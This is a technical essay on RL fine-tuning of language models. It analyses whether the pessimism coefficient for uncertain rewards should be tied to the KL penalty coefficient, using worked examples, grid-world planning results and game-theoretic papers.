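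These guarantees give sufficient conditions, so they do not prove that the simpler methods must fail. But *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under a KL penalty. Staying close to the reference policy therefore does not remove the need for data on the responses that the trained policy will favour.

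An explicit adversary is not automatically better. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the KL penalty from the objective and give an adversary a fixed total budget for changing the rewards of all responses to a prompt. When they trained a language model for the best worst-case reward, its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard algorithm that optimised the learned reward directly. Training to minimise the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same perturbed reward, raised the peak to 1.43. The budget is separate from any KL coefficient, but it too does not measure how well the data support each response's score.

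### A gamble with nearly the same average

The duality concerns mistakes in the reward function and offers no protection against bad luck. Ashlag and colleagues prove this for conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For any strength of entropy regularisation, any such fraction and any amount M, they construct a problem in which regularisation lowers this average by M.

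Their construction needs only two actions. One gives a sure return, and the other is a gamble with a very slightly lower average return and a small chance of a large loss. Without regularisation, the best policy always takes the sure return. With an entropy bonus, it gambles about half the time because the two averages are nearly equal. The loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that a larger win keeps the average the same.

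For example, suppose the sure return is 1, and the gamble loses 80 with probability 0.1 and wins about 9.99 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the policy gambles 49.75% of the time. Its worst tenth of returns averages about −39, compared with 1 for the unregularised policy. If the loss is 800 and the win about 90, the gamble's average and the policy's choice probabilities stay the same, but the worst tenth of returns averages below −390.

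A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant, so it produces the same behaviour. With another reference policy, the result depends on how often that policy gambles. If the reference policy never gambles, the trained policy can't either, but this protection comes from the reference policy and not from the adversary.

The gamble in this theorem is an example of outcome risk, because the agent knows the odds. But the arithmetic is the same if the second action is a finished response and the two returns are its possible true rewards. The KL-penalised objective uses only the average, 0.99, so at β = 1 the policy still gives this response almost half the time. With β unchanged, a pessimism coefficient of θ = 0.01 lowers the response's effective reward to about −3.6, and the policy then gives it about 1% of the time.

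## What happens when one number sets both the KL penalty and the pessimism

Hahami and colleagues state the tied rule, θ = 1/β, most fully. They consider a developer who has trained several reward models on the same task and has to combine their scores. Common rules are to take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, and developers have had little theory to help them choose. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They don't train a policy, so they give no evidence that the tied value of θ works better than any other.

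### An optimistic and a pessimistic effective reward

The paper contains two derivations, and they treat uncertainty in opposite ways. One is Bayesian. Suppose each response is either "optimal" or not, and the probability that it is optimal is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is 0. Given that a response is optimal, Bayes' rule multiplies its reference probability by exp(r/β), which reproduces the usual optimal policy. If the reward is uncertain, the multiplier becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. The policy then treats the response as if it had the certain reward

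β log E[exp(r/β)].

This value is never below the average reward. For a normal distribution it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty about a response's reward makes the response more attractive. Ortega and Braun's warning about agents that treat the environment's move as their own applies here, because the formula scores a response as though the policy could choose which of its possible rewards is the true one.

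The pessimistic derivation brings in an adversary, who replaces the believed distribution p over a response's reward with another distribution Q and pays β for each nat of divergence:

effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q || p) }.

The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting it gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. This is the entropic risk measure with θ = 1/β, and it equals μ − σ²/(2β) when rewards are normally distributed.

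The Bayesian derivation supports the tie better than the adversarial one does. In the Bayesian derivation, β enters through the policy's own objective, and there is no second coefficient to choose. In the adversarial one, β sets the penalty for changing a belief about a reward, and nothing in the policy's KL penalty determines how large that penalty should be. Hahami and colleagues adopt the tie for simplicity, but they also suggest cβ as the general form of the adversary's penalty coefficient, where c expresses how pessimistic the designer wants to be relative to the strength of the KL penalty. The pessimism coefficient is then θ = 1/(cβ), so the tied rule is the case c = 1, and a smaller c means more pessimism. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the tied value a "principled default", which is a stronger description than the derivation supports.

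Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −1, the average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β, with θ = 1/β | Optimistic effective reward | Pessimistic effective reward | Normal shortcut, 1.4 − 1.44/(2β) | Adversary's probability of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
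| 1 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.84 | −5.80 | 1.00 |

The pessimistic score thus approaches the average score as β becomes very large and the lowest score as β becomes very small. The usual approximation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and it is again too low when β is small.

The effect on the policy's multiplier, w = exp(r/β), also shows that c = 1 is arbitrary. The Bayesian derivation uses the arithmetic mean of w over the possible rewards, training on the average reward amounts to using the geometric mean, and the tied pessimistic rule uses the harmonic mean. For the ten reward models at β = 1, these means are 5.98, 4.06 and 1.53. Other values of c give other power means, with exponent −1/c, and nothing about reward models singles out the harmonic mean.

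A larger β weakens this adversary but strengthens the implicit one from the previous section, because β scales the penalty on a different player in each game. Here the adversary is penalized for changing a belief. In the game derived from the KL penalty, the policy is penalized, and the adversary's changes to the rewards are the slopes of that penalty. As β rises from 0.1 to 10, the tied rule's deduction for a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1 falls from 5 to 0.05, while the implicit adversary's largest possible cut to a response that the reference policy gives half the time rises from 0.07 to 6.9. A designer who raises β to be "more conservative" therefore gets more protection against changes to the rewards but less against mistaken beliefs about them.

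### Three responses that need two numbers

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, each with a normally distributed reward. A routine answer has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, an ambitious answer has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and a poor answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

The designer wants to keep the policy close to the reference policy and to treat the ambitious answer with caution, so chooses β = 4 and θ = 1. The effective rewards are then 0.875 for the routine answer, 0 for the ambitious one and −0.125 for the poor one. Dividing the difference between two effective rewards by β gives the change in the two answers' log-odds from the reference policy. This change is 0.25 for the routine answer over the poor one and −0.22 for the ambitious answer over the routine one, so training multiplies the first probability ratio by 1.28 and the second by 0.80.

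The routine and poor answers have the same variance, so the log-odds between them are 1/β for any θ. Log-odds of 0.25 therefore require β = 4, which under the tied rule sets θ to 0.25. The ambitious answer's effective reward rises to 1.5 and the routine answer's to 0.97. The log-odds between these two become +0.13, so the policy now favours the ambitious answer, which the designer wanted it to avoid.

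The designer could instead lower β until the ambitious answer is less likely than the routine one by the intended amount. The log-odds between these two answers under the tied rule are 1/β − 1.875/β², which equals −0.22 at β = 1.43. But the log-odds between the routine and poor answers are then 0.70, almost three times the intended value. No single β gives both intended log-odds. The table shows the probabilities when the reference policy gives each answer with probability 1/3.

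| Setting | Routine over poor | Ambitious over routine | Routine | Ambitious | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4, θ = 1 (intended) | 0.25 | −0.22 | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| β = 4, θ = 0.25 (tied) | 0.25 | +0.13 | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| β = 1.43, θ = 0.70 (tied) | 0.70 | −0.22 | 43% | 35% | 22% |

The policy in the last row also diverges from the reference policy about six times as much as the intended policy does (0.038 nats instead of 0.006). The general form θ = cβ solves the problem for this prompt, since β = 4 and c = 1/4 give θ = 1.

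### What each coefficient controls

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy for normally distributed rewards shows why the example needs two numbers:

log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = μ/β − θσ²/(2β) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every response to the prompt. The weight on the mean is 1/β and the weight on the variance is θ/(2β). A designer who can choose β and θ freely can set these weights to any two positive numbers. Under the tied rule, the variance's weight is 1/(2β²), so choosing the weight on the mean also fixes the weight on the variance.

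Separate coefficients make no difference in two cases. If every response to a prompt has the same variance, the variance term becomes part of the constant and θ has no effect. If the variance is a linear function of the mean, σ² = k + mμ, the whole expression depends on μ alone, with weight (1 − θm/2)/β, and changing θ has the same effect as changing β. The tied rule can still cause problems in this second case if m is positive. The tied weight on μ is then (1/β)(1 − m/(2β)), which peaks at β = m. Lowering β below m makes the policy respond less to the average reward, and below m/2 the policy favours responses with lower averages.

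β still affects caution when θ is set separately, because β divides both terms. If the designer in the example lowers β from 4 to 2 and keeps θ at 1, the log-odds double to 0.50 and −0.44, so the policy is tilted twice as strongly against the ambitious answer. To keep the variance's weight constant while lowering β, the designer has to lower θ in the same proportion.

θ alone determines how mean reward trades off against variance. At any β, one response gains on another whenever its extra mean reward exceeds θ/2 times its extra variance. In the example, the ambitious answer's mean reward is higher by 1 and its variance by 3.75, so it gains on the routine one if θ is below 0.53. The coefficient β determines how much it gains. Under the tied rule, halving β doubles the weight on the mean and quadruples the weight on the variance, so it changes which responses gain as well as how far the policy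 moves.

### A controller that lowers pessimism as the policy drifts

The tie matters most when β changes during training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore used the controller mentioned earlier, which adjusts β to reach a target divergence. At each step, the controller computes

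e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. A single step changes β by at most 2%. If the divergence stays at least 20% above the target, β doubles in 35 steps, and under the tied rule θ halves over the same steps.

Under the tied rule, raising β lowers θ, even when growing disagreement among the reward models is a reason for more pessimism. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) measured the variance among five reward models' scores while a policy trained on their average. The variance grew almost threefold by the end of training, and about 2.5-fold when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. If the variance triples while the controller doubles β, the tied rule's deduction grows by a factor of only 1.5, whereas with a fixed θ it would triple.

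Suppose the tied rule is applied to the three responses and β starts at 1.5. The policy gives the routine answer 42% of the time and the ambitious one 36%. If the policy overshoots its target on other prompts, the controller raises β. After 12 steps at the maximum rate, β passes 1.875 and the ambitious answer becomes more common than the routine one. By the time β reaches 4, the policy gives the ambitious answer 39% of the time, compared with 33% for the reference policy. The controller raised β to bring the policy back towards the reference, but on this prompt the increase made the policy favour the answer with the most doubtful reward even more.

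One argument for using a single number is that a higher β also brings the whole policy closer to the reference policy, where reward models are usually more accurate. This may make up for some of the lost pessimism, though not in the case of a response like the ambitious answer.

Wang and colleagues adjust their adversary in the opposite direction. Their method has no KL penalty in the objective, but it measures the divergence from the reference policy and makes the adversary's budget for changing rewards grow in proportion to it. They justify this with an upper bound on the reward model's average error:

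E_π[error] ≤ (1/λ) ( KL(π || π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ × error)] ), for any λ > 0.

The last term depends only on the reference policy, so only the divergence changes the bound during training. This upper bound allows for larger errors as the policy drifts but doesn't show that they occur. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the growing budget did better than a fixed one. The comparison used worst-case regret, a small language model as the policy and a second reward model as the judge, so it is better evidence for growing the budget than for any particular formula for θ.

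Adaptive controllers have become less common. Lambert describes a return to small fixed coefficients or none, and notes that TRL, a popular training library, has deleted its adaptive controller. Another library, verl, has offered both fixed and adaptive controllers. The same problem arises without an adaptive controller whenever a developer raises β by hand after seeing a run drift too far.

### Very small coefficients

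Developers often set β low for reasons unrelated to how much they distrust the reward. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model trained for reasoning, used a KL coefficient of 0.001, which the tied rule would turn into θ = 1,000. In verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, 0.001 is also the default coefficient for a KL term in the training loss, though that term is off by default. With no KL penalty, β is 0, and under the tied rule only the worst case counts.

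A small β is most common where the reward is most reliable. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that developers who could check rewards against known answers reduced β from 0.04 to 0.001 and in several cases dropped the penalty. Its experiments used β = 0 when the reward included accuracy against a known answer. They used β = 0.05 for long answers with no known solution, where the policy could earn reward by giving the same generic answer every time. The tied rule would apply unlimited pessimism to the reward checked against known answers and θ = 20 to the more easily exploited one.

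θ would not matter if a checkable reward had no uncertainty, but real checks make mistakes. Suppose a program passes its tests but still has a 1% chance of being wrong, so its true reward is 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. Its effective reward is 0.98 at θ = 1 and 0.005 at θ = 1,000.

The tie also defeats the purpose of lowering β here. With β = 0.001 and training on the average reward, the policy would favour this program by a factor of e⁹⁹⁰ over one that certainly fails. Under the tied rule, the factor is 100, the reciprocal of the chance that the program is wrong. It is already about 100 at β = 0.1, and lowering β further cannot raise it above 100. If a developer weakened the KL penalty so that the policy could move, the added pessimism would cancel the extra freedom on responses with even a slight chance of failure.

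Using the worst case can be sensible, for example when the designer thinks that any one of a few reward models might be the only correct one, but that is a judgement about the reward models. Ziegler and colleagues list several purposes for the KL penalty: to keep the policy's responses varied, to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and, in their tasks on writing style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the second concerns errors in the reward. In Lambert's more recent example of training an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to 0. In both cases, the choice of β was not much of a guide to how far to trust an individual score.

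Judging from the available numbers, the tied value can be very far from what works. In experiments that a later section examines, Coste and colleagues trained with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and subtracted 0.1 times the variance, whereas the tied rule would have subtracted 50 times the variance.

### Very large coefficients

Hahami and colleagues advise that when β is large, training on the average score is essentially optimal, because all the rules for combining scores converge on it. This is correct for the tied rule, where θ = 1/β goes to zero as β grows. If θ is chosen separately, the effective reward μ − θσ²/2 does not depend on β, so a stronger KL penalty is no reason to ignore the variance.

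The resulting policies differ only slightly, because a large β keeps every policy close to the reference. At β = 100 and θ = 1, the log-odds between the ambitious and routine answers are about −0.009, and training on the average would make them +0.010. Either change in behaviour would be hard to notice, but the possible benefit from training is equally small. Under the designer's own objective, with θ = 1 and the KL penalty included, the best policy improves on the reference policy by about 0.001, while the policy trained on the average is worse than the reference policy by about 0.003. Both amounts shrink in proportion to 1/β, so raising β further reduces the loss from training on the average but never makes it the better choice.

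Whether a given β is large depends on the scale of the rewards and their uncertainty. The tied rule gives nearly the same policy as the average only if σ²/(2β) varies much less across responses than μ does. In the three-response example with β = 4, subtracting this term lowers the ambitious answer's reward by 0.5, a quarter of its mean.

### The case for tying them

The most obvious advantage of tying the two coefficients is that there is one fewer setting to choose. Testing every combination of five values for each coefficient would take 25 training runs, compared with five under the tied rule, and every run of a large model is expensive. For a developer with no information about how to choose θ, 1/β is a first guess that at least has the right unit.

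The saving requires a better-calibrated uncertainty estimate. If a reward ensemble's standard deviation is half the true error, its variance is a quarter of what it should be. A developer who can set θ freely can multiply θ by four to get the correct deduction, but the tied rule does not allow this. Hahami and colleagues concede that free variance weights may have compensated for poor calibration in earlier work, and that calibration becomes essential once β sets the weight. They also calculate that with five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. That error affects any rule that uses the variance, but only a free θ lets the developer correct a consistent bias by testing several values.

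A better argument for using one number for both comes from changes in the reward's scale. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because the scale of the rewards matters when β is fixed. They add that an edit meant to remove one bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, also changes the scale of its rewards. Normalisation changes the scale too, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing rewards by their standard deviation amounts to rescaling the coefficient of the KL penalty.

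Suppose a developer replaces a reward model with one whose scores are s times as large. To keep the same policy, the developer has to multiply β by s and divide θ by s. Under the tied rule, changing β also changes θ by the right amount, but a developer who sets θ separately has to remember to make both changes. If the developer in the three-response example doubled all the rewards and raised β from 4 to 8 but left θ at 1, the pessimism would be twice as strong as before in terms of the original rewards.

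This argument is weaker than it seems. The tied rule does not correct β itself, so if the reward's scale changes without anyone noticing, the policy changes under either approach. The consistency also doesn't depend on c = 1. If θ = 1/(cβ) for any fixed c, multiplying β by s divides θ by s. The argument therefore supports expressing pessimism as a ratio to the KL coefficient, but it doesn't support any particular ratio. A developer can search over c and still have only β to adjust when the reward's scale changes.

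A fixed c does not solve the problems that arise when β changes for reasons other than a change of units. With c = 1/4, the intended policy in the example has β = 4 and θ = 1. If a controller then raises β to 8 to hold the policy closer, θ falls to 0.5 and the ambitious answer narrowly becomes the favoured one again. The formula changes θ in the same way whatever the reason for the change in β.

Normalising the rewards keeps the KL penalty and the pessimism separate. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses. β and θ then both apply to rewards in a standard unit. A new reward model needs only a new normalisation, and β can be changed without changing θ. The uncertainty estimate must be scaled to match, by dividing the variance by the square of the reward's standard deviation.

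The scaling is less simple in GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. Because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt, so does the effective KL coefficient. Suppose β is 0.04 and the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the original units of reward, the KL coefficient for that prompt is 0.02, so a developer who subtracts the variance before normalising would need θ = 50 to follow the tied rule, rather than the 25 calculated from the nominal β. For a second prompt with a standard deviation of 2, θ would be 12.5. Keeping the tie exact would thus make the policy four times as pessimistic on the first prompt as on the second, only because the first prompt's sampled responses had more similar scores.

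## Separate parameters for the policy and for beliefs about the world

Free-energy theory does not require the tied rule. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) covers the general case, in which an agent has one inverse temperature for departing from a prior policy and a second, of either sign, for departing from its beliefs about the world. The experiments use agents moving around small grids, but the same formulas apply to a language model with an uncertain reward.

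### A penalty for each departure

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Here the agent does not know these transition probabilities, but has a Bayesian belief about them, μ, which it updates as it observes transitions. This belief can still be wrong, for example because the agent started with a bad prior. In the theory, the agent can therefore plan with a distorted belief, ψ, which gives more weight than μ does to models of the world in which things go badly, or to models in which they go well.

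The paper's symbols need translating. Its θ stands for the unknown transition probabilities, so m is used for a candidate set of them below.

| Quantity | Symbol in the planning paper | Equivalent in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature for the policy | α | 1/β, one over the KL coefficient |
| Inverse temperature for beliefs | β | −θ, where θ is the pessimism coefficient |
| Prior policy | ρ | π_ref, the reference policy |

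Let U(a,m) be the value of action a if model m is correct. This is the expected reward plus the value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ and averaged over the possible next states. In fine-tuning notation, the agent solves

max over π, min over ψ of { E_π[ E_ψ[U(a,m)] + (1/θ) KL(ψ || μ) ] − β KL(π || π_ref) }.

The policy incurs a penalty of β for each nat by which it departs from the reference policy, and an adversary incurs a penalty of 1/θ for each nat by which it distorts the belief. If θ is negative, the minimum over ψ becomes a maximum and the agent is optimistic.

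The inner minimum has the same solution as in the pessimistic derivation by Hahami and colleagues, with 1/θ replacing β as the adversary's price. For each action, the best distorted belief is

ψ*(m|a) ∝ μ(m|a) exp(−θU(a,m)).

The action's effective value is

Ũ(a) = −(1/θ) log E_μ[ exp(−θU(a,m)) ].

What remains is the usual KL-penalised choice, with the optimal policy π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(Ũ(a)/β). The value of the whole decision is

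V = β log E_ref[ ( E_μ[exp(−θU(a,m))] )^(−1/(βθ)) ].

The inner average is over models of the world, which the agent cannot choose, and the outer average is over its own actions. The exponent −1/(βθ) converts from one inverse temperature to the other. The tied rule sets this exponent to −1, but the derivation works for any non-zero value.

The two coefficients also come from separate limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues start with a limit on how far, in bits, the policy may move from the prior policy, and the KL coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit. A separate limit on how far the belief may move gives the multiplier 1/θ. The two multipliers are equal only if the designer happens to choose limits that make them equal.

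U is already an average over next states, so the agent is neutral about chance with known probabilities. Suppose a tile sends the agent to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with known, equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the tile is worth 0.5 at every θ. If the tile instead always leads to the same one of these states, and the agent has no idea which, U is either 0 or 1 and the tile is worth 0.38 at θ = 1. Earlier free-energy papers, including Ortega and Braun's on thermodynamics, applied the second KL penalty to the transitions themselves, so their agents also reacted to chance with known probabilities.

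This adversary, unlike the one implicit in the KL penalty, distorts the belief about each action separately, regardless of how often the policy takes that action. An agent that moves towards a well-understood action therefore receives no deduction for uncertainty, though the KL penalty still applies.

### Value iteration and its limits

To plan over many steps, Grau-Moya and colleagues use value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly improves the guesses. In each round, the algorithm uses the current guesses to calculate U for every state, action and candidate model. It averages exp(−θU) over the belief to get each action's effective value, then combines the actions with the outer formula to get the state's new value. Once the values have almost stopped changing, it returns the values, the policy and the distorted beliefs.

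Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, exactly one set of values solves the problem and the algorithm converges to it. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and initial guesses of zero, 66 rounds bring every value within 0.01 of the solution. Neither coefficient appears in this bound, and the proof covers both optimism and pessimism, so separating the coefficients doesn't increase the number of rounds needed. A single round can still take a lot of computation, because the average over models may involve many unknown probabilities. The proof also doesn't show which coefficients to choose.

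Three familiar planners are limits of the formula:

| Planner | KL coefficient β | Pessimism coefficient θ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, which knows the transition probabilities | Approaches 0 | Any value, because there is no uncertainty to distort |
| Bayesian planner, which takes the best action on average under its belief | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Robust planner, which prepares for the worst model it considers possible | Approaches 0 | Approaches infinity |

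All three have a vanishing KL penalty, which implies unlimited pessimism under the tied rule. An agent that is uncertain about the world can therefore become a robust planner under that rule, but it cannot become a Bayesian planner.

### Four routes through a grid

The first experiment shows how each coefficient affects an agent's plan. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into a hole and loses 0.01 for each ordinary step. After reaching the goal or a hole, it returns to the start. Some squares are "chance tiles", which push the agent to a neighbouring square with probabilities it does not know. The reference policy gives every available move the same probability, γ is 0.9, and the agent's beliefs about the chance tiles are uniform and stay fixed.

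Grau-Moya and colleagues tested four agents, one for each combination of α (3 or 11) and their β (400 or −400). Each agent preferred a different route.

| | Pessimistic, θ = 400 | Optimistic, θ = −400 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 (KL coefficient 0.33) | Upper broad corridor | Lower broad corridor |
| α = 11 (KL coefficient 0.09) | Upper narrow corridor | Lower narrow corridor, across two chance tiles |

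The KL coefficient determined how wide a route the agent took. With α = 3, the agent stayed close to a reference policy that moves at random, so it often stepped in the wrong direction. Its plan accounted for this by avoiding narrow corridors, where a wrong step could end in a hole. With α = 11, the agent moved precisely enough to take the shorter, narrow route. The pessimism coefficient determined whether the agent avoided the chance tiles by going through the upper part of the grid or relied on them to push it in a helpful direction.

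These values of θ are extreme. At θ = 400 the adversary's penalty is only 0.0025 per nat, a quarter of the penalty for one ordinary step, so the agent plans for nearly the worst case. The tied rule would give θ = 3 and θ = 11 for these two policies, so both agents would be pessimistic, and the more precise one would always be the more pessimistic. Grau-Moya and colleagues designed the grid to have a suitable route for every combination, so the experiment shows that the coefficients can act separately but not how often this matters in practice.

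### Learning about the chance tiles

In the second experiment, the agent moved for 300 steps, planning again before each move and updating its beliefs whenever it entered a chance tile. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 5 and 20 for their β with α fixed at 12, then values of 5, 8 and 12 for α with β fixed at 0.2. They counted visits to chance tiles and, after each belief update, simulated ten runs of 2,000 steps using the agent's current belief model to estimate the average reward.

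A lower α made the agent explore more by making its moves more random, but this randomness could also permanently lower its average reward. If two moves differ in value by 0.1 and the reference policy gives them equal probability, an agent with α = 5 makes the worse move 38% of the time and one with α = 12 makes it 23% of the time. Once the agent knows the values of the moves, more data about the grid does not change these rates.

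Greater optimism also led to more exploration, without lasting harm to performance. As data accumulate, the belief concentrates on the true transition probabilities, and every θ then gives the same effective value. For a roughly normal belief whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of observations, ten times as much data reduces the adjustment θσ²/2 to a tenth. Early on, very optimistic agents could persist with bad plans, and the least optimistic agent did better at the very beginning.

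All three values of β in this experiment were positive, so Grau-Moya and colleagues did not test a pessimistic learner. This gap is important because the effect of θ fades only if the agent collects data about what it is unsure of. The pessimistic agents in the first experiment planned routes that avoided the chance tiles. A learner that did the same would get no new information about those tiles and could remain wrong about them indefinitely. The planner also treats its belief as fixed within each plan, so it gives no value to what it could learn by visiting them.

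Fine-tuning has a similar problem if developers collect new human comparisons of responses from a pessimistic policy. Such a policy seldom produces the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, so the developers seldom get labels for them. With separate coefficients, a developer could use a negative θ to pick responses for labelling and a positive θ to train the policy that users will see, with the same KL coefficient for both. The tied rule doesn't allow this, because a positive β always gives a positive θ.

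### When the reward function is the unknown

The theory applies to ordinary RLHF if the prompt is treated as the state and a complete response as the action. There is no next state to predict, so m is a candidate reward function, U is the reward r_m(x,y), and μ is the belief about that reward after training on human comparisons. The reward distribution that Hahami and colleagues assign to each response plays the same role as μ. The action's effective value is then the response's effective reward, and the derivation does not require θ to equal 1/β. The designer in the earlier three-response example, who wanted β = 4 and θ = 1, would set the planning paper's α to 0.25 and its β to −1. The calculation is also much easier than in the grid, because each response needs only a distribution over one number, which a reward ensemble can estimate.

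More data can reduce the deduction for risk without changing the KL penalty, as in the grid. If new comparisons reduce the variance of a response's reward from 1 to 0.1, the deduction at θ = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.05 with no change of settings. The KL penalty weakens only if the developer lowers β. This makes θ better than β for making a policy more cautious when less is known about its rewards, as long as the uncertainty estimate is reasonably accurate.

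The planning formula fits fine-tuning less well in one respect, because its adversary may choose a different reward function for every response, while people's preferences form a single function that scores all of them. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and the other reverses them. Response C is worth 0.4 under both. At θ = 2 the formula gives A and B an effective reward of 0.28 each, so it ranks C above both. But a policy that produces A and B equally often earns 0.5 on average under either function, and an adversary limited to one function for all responses could not lower that.

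The hedge protects the average over many users, but half of them still get a response worth 0, so whether it deserves credit depends on what the designer cares about. Using an adversary with a single reward function for all responses would also lose the simple closed form, because the deduction for A would depend on how often the policy gives B. Whether to use such an adversary is a separate choice from the value of θ.

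### A separate coefficient for every decision

The planning paper uses one coefficient for all actions and one for all beliefs. Ortega and colleagues had already allowed more variety in their 2015 paper, where every node of a decision tree has its own inverse temperature, λ(s). The certainty equivalent of node s is

F(s) = (1/λ(s)) log Σ_x Q(x|s) exp( λ(s) [R(x|s) + F(sx)] ),

where Q gives the prior probability of each transition x, R is its immediate reward and F(sx) is the value of the node it leads to. Grau-Moya and colleagues' planner corresponds to a tree with λ = 1/β where the agent acts, λ = −θ where the unknown model is settled and λ close to zero where known chance acts. A fine-tuning designer could go further and use a small θ for mathematics problems with checkable answers and a larger one for essays, without changing the KL coefficient.

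Ortega and colleagues also show that a whole tree can be rewritten with a single inverse temperature if the rewards change to match, as in the one-step case. Separate coefficients are still necessary, because this conversion only moves the second parameter into the rewards, and calculating the new rewards requires the original θ. For example, a response whose true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an effective reward of 0.38 at θ = 1. Getting the same effective reward and the same distorted belief at θ = 4 requires replacing the two possible rewards with 0.28 and 0.53.

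Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, use separate coefficients for a different reason. They divide a decision among several units, such as managers and specialists, and give each unit its own coefficient because some can process more information than others. All their coefficients are positive, and none represents distrust of a belief. But the paper is further evidence that using one inverse temperature for everything is a simplification, not a consequence of the theory.

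### An opponent with its own inverse temperature

In a game, the second coefficient describes a real opponent. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) presents a method for adjusting the strength of computer opponents so that people can enjoy playing against them. The method gives the player and the opponent separate KL penalties for departing from uniformly random play. The opponent's inverse temperature can be positive or negative, so the opponent can be anything from cooperative to hostile.

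They proved that the game has one value for any such pair of coefficients, whichever side optimises first. They then tested the method on a small grid where two agents could block each other's way to an object. With the player's inverse temperature fixed at 20, they varied the opponent's from −20 to 20. The player earned little against a strongly hostile opponent and much more against a weak or cooperative one. Lowering the player's inverse temperature to 5 reduced its reward slightly. In the video game Pong, a player with an inverse temperature of 20 lost on average to an opponent with an inverse temperature of −50.

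Separate coefficients also let the researchers estimate an opponent's inverse temperature from its moves. On the grid, their estimates converged to the true values of 5 and −10 from three starting guesses. In Pong, they set the player's inverse temperature to the absolute value of the estimate plus an adjustable margin. With no margin and a hostile opponent, the two inverse temperatures are equal in size and opposite in sign, as the tied rule requires. This setting brought the player's average reward to about zero, an even match.

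Setting the two parameters equal made sense in Pong because the researchers wanted both sides to be equally strong and could measure the opponent's strength. With an uncertain reward, a designer has no reason to want the policy evenly matched with an imaginary adversary, and has no moves from which to estimate θ, because the true reward of a response does not react to the policy.

In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020) note that with fixed KL penalties, the two players' policies may be far from a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The 2018 paper proves that the penalised game has a single value, but this can differ from the value of the original game. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras therefore use equilibrium policies, recalculated during learning,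 as the reference policies, and lower both inverse temperatures so that the players follow them more and more closely. In fine-tuning, too, a free θ does not remove the distortion that the KL penalty introduces, which depends on β and on the quality of the reference policy.

### Evidence from people

Some of the same researchers have tested whether these theories describe human choices. The results are relevant to how many parameters are needed to describe a decision-maker, but they don't determine how cautious a language model should be.

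The earliest of these experiments involved chance with known odds. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), people steered a virtual ball that also moved at random. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011), people chose between a movement that took a fixed effort and one whose effort varied. In both experiments, people responded to the variability of the cost as well as its average. Participants did not have to infer anything hidden in either task, so these results don't show whether people distrust their beliefs.

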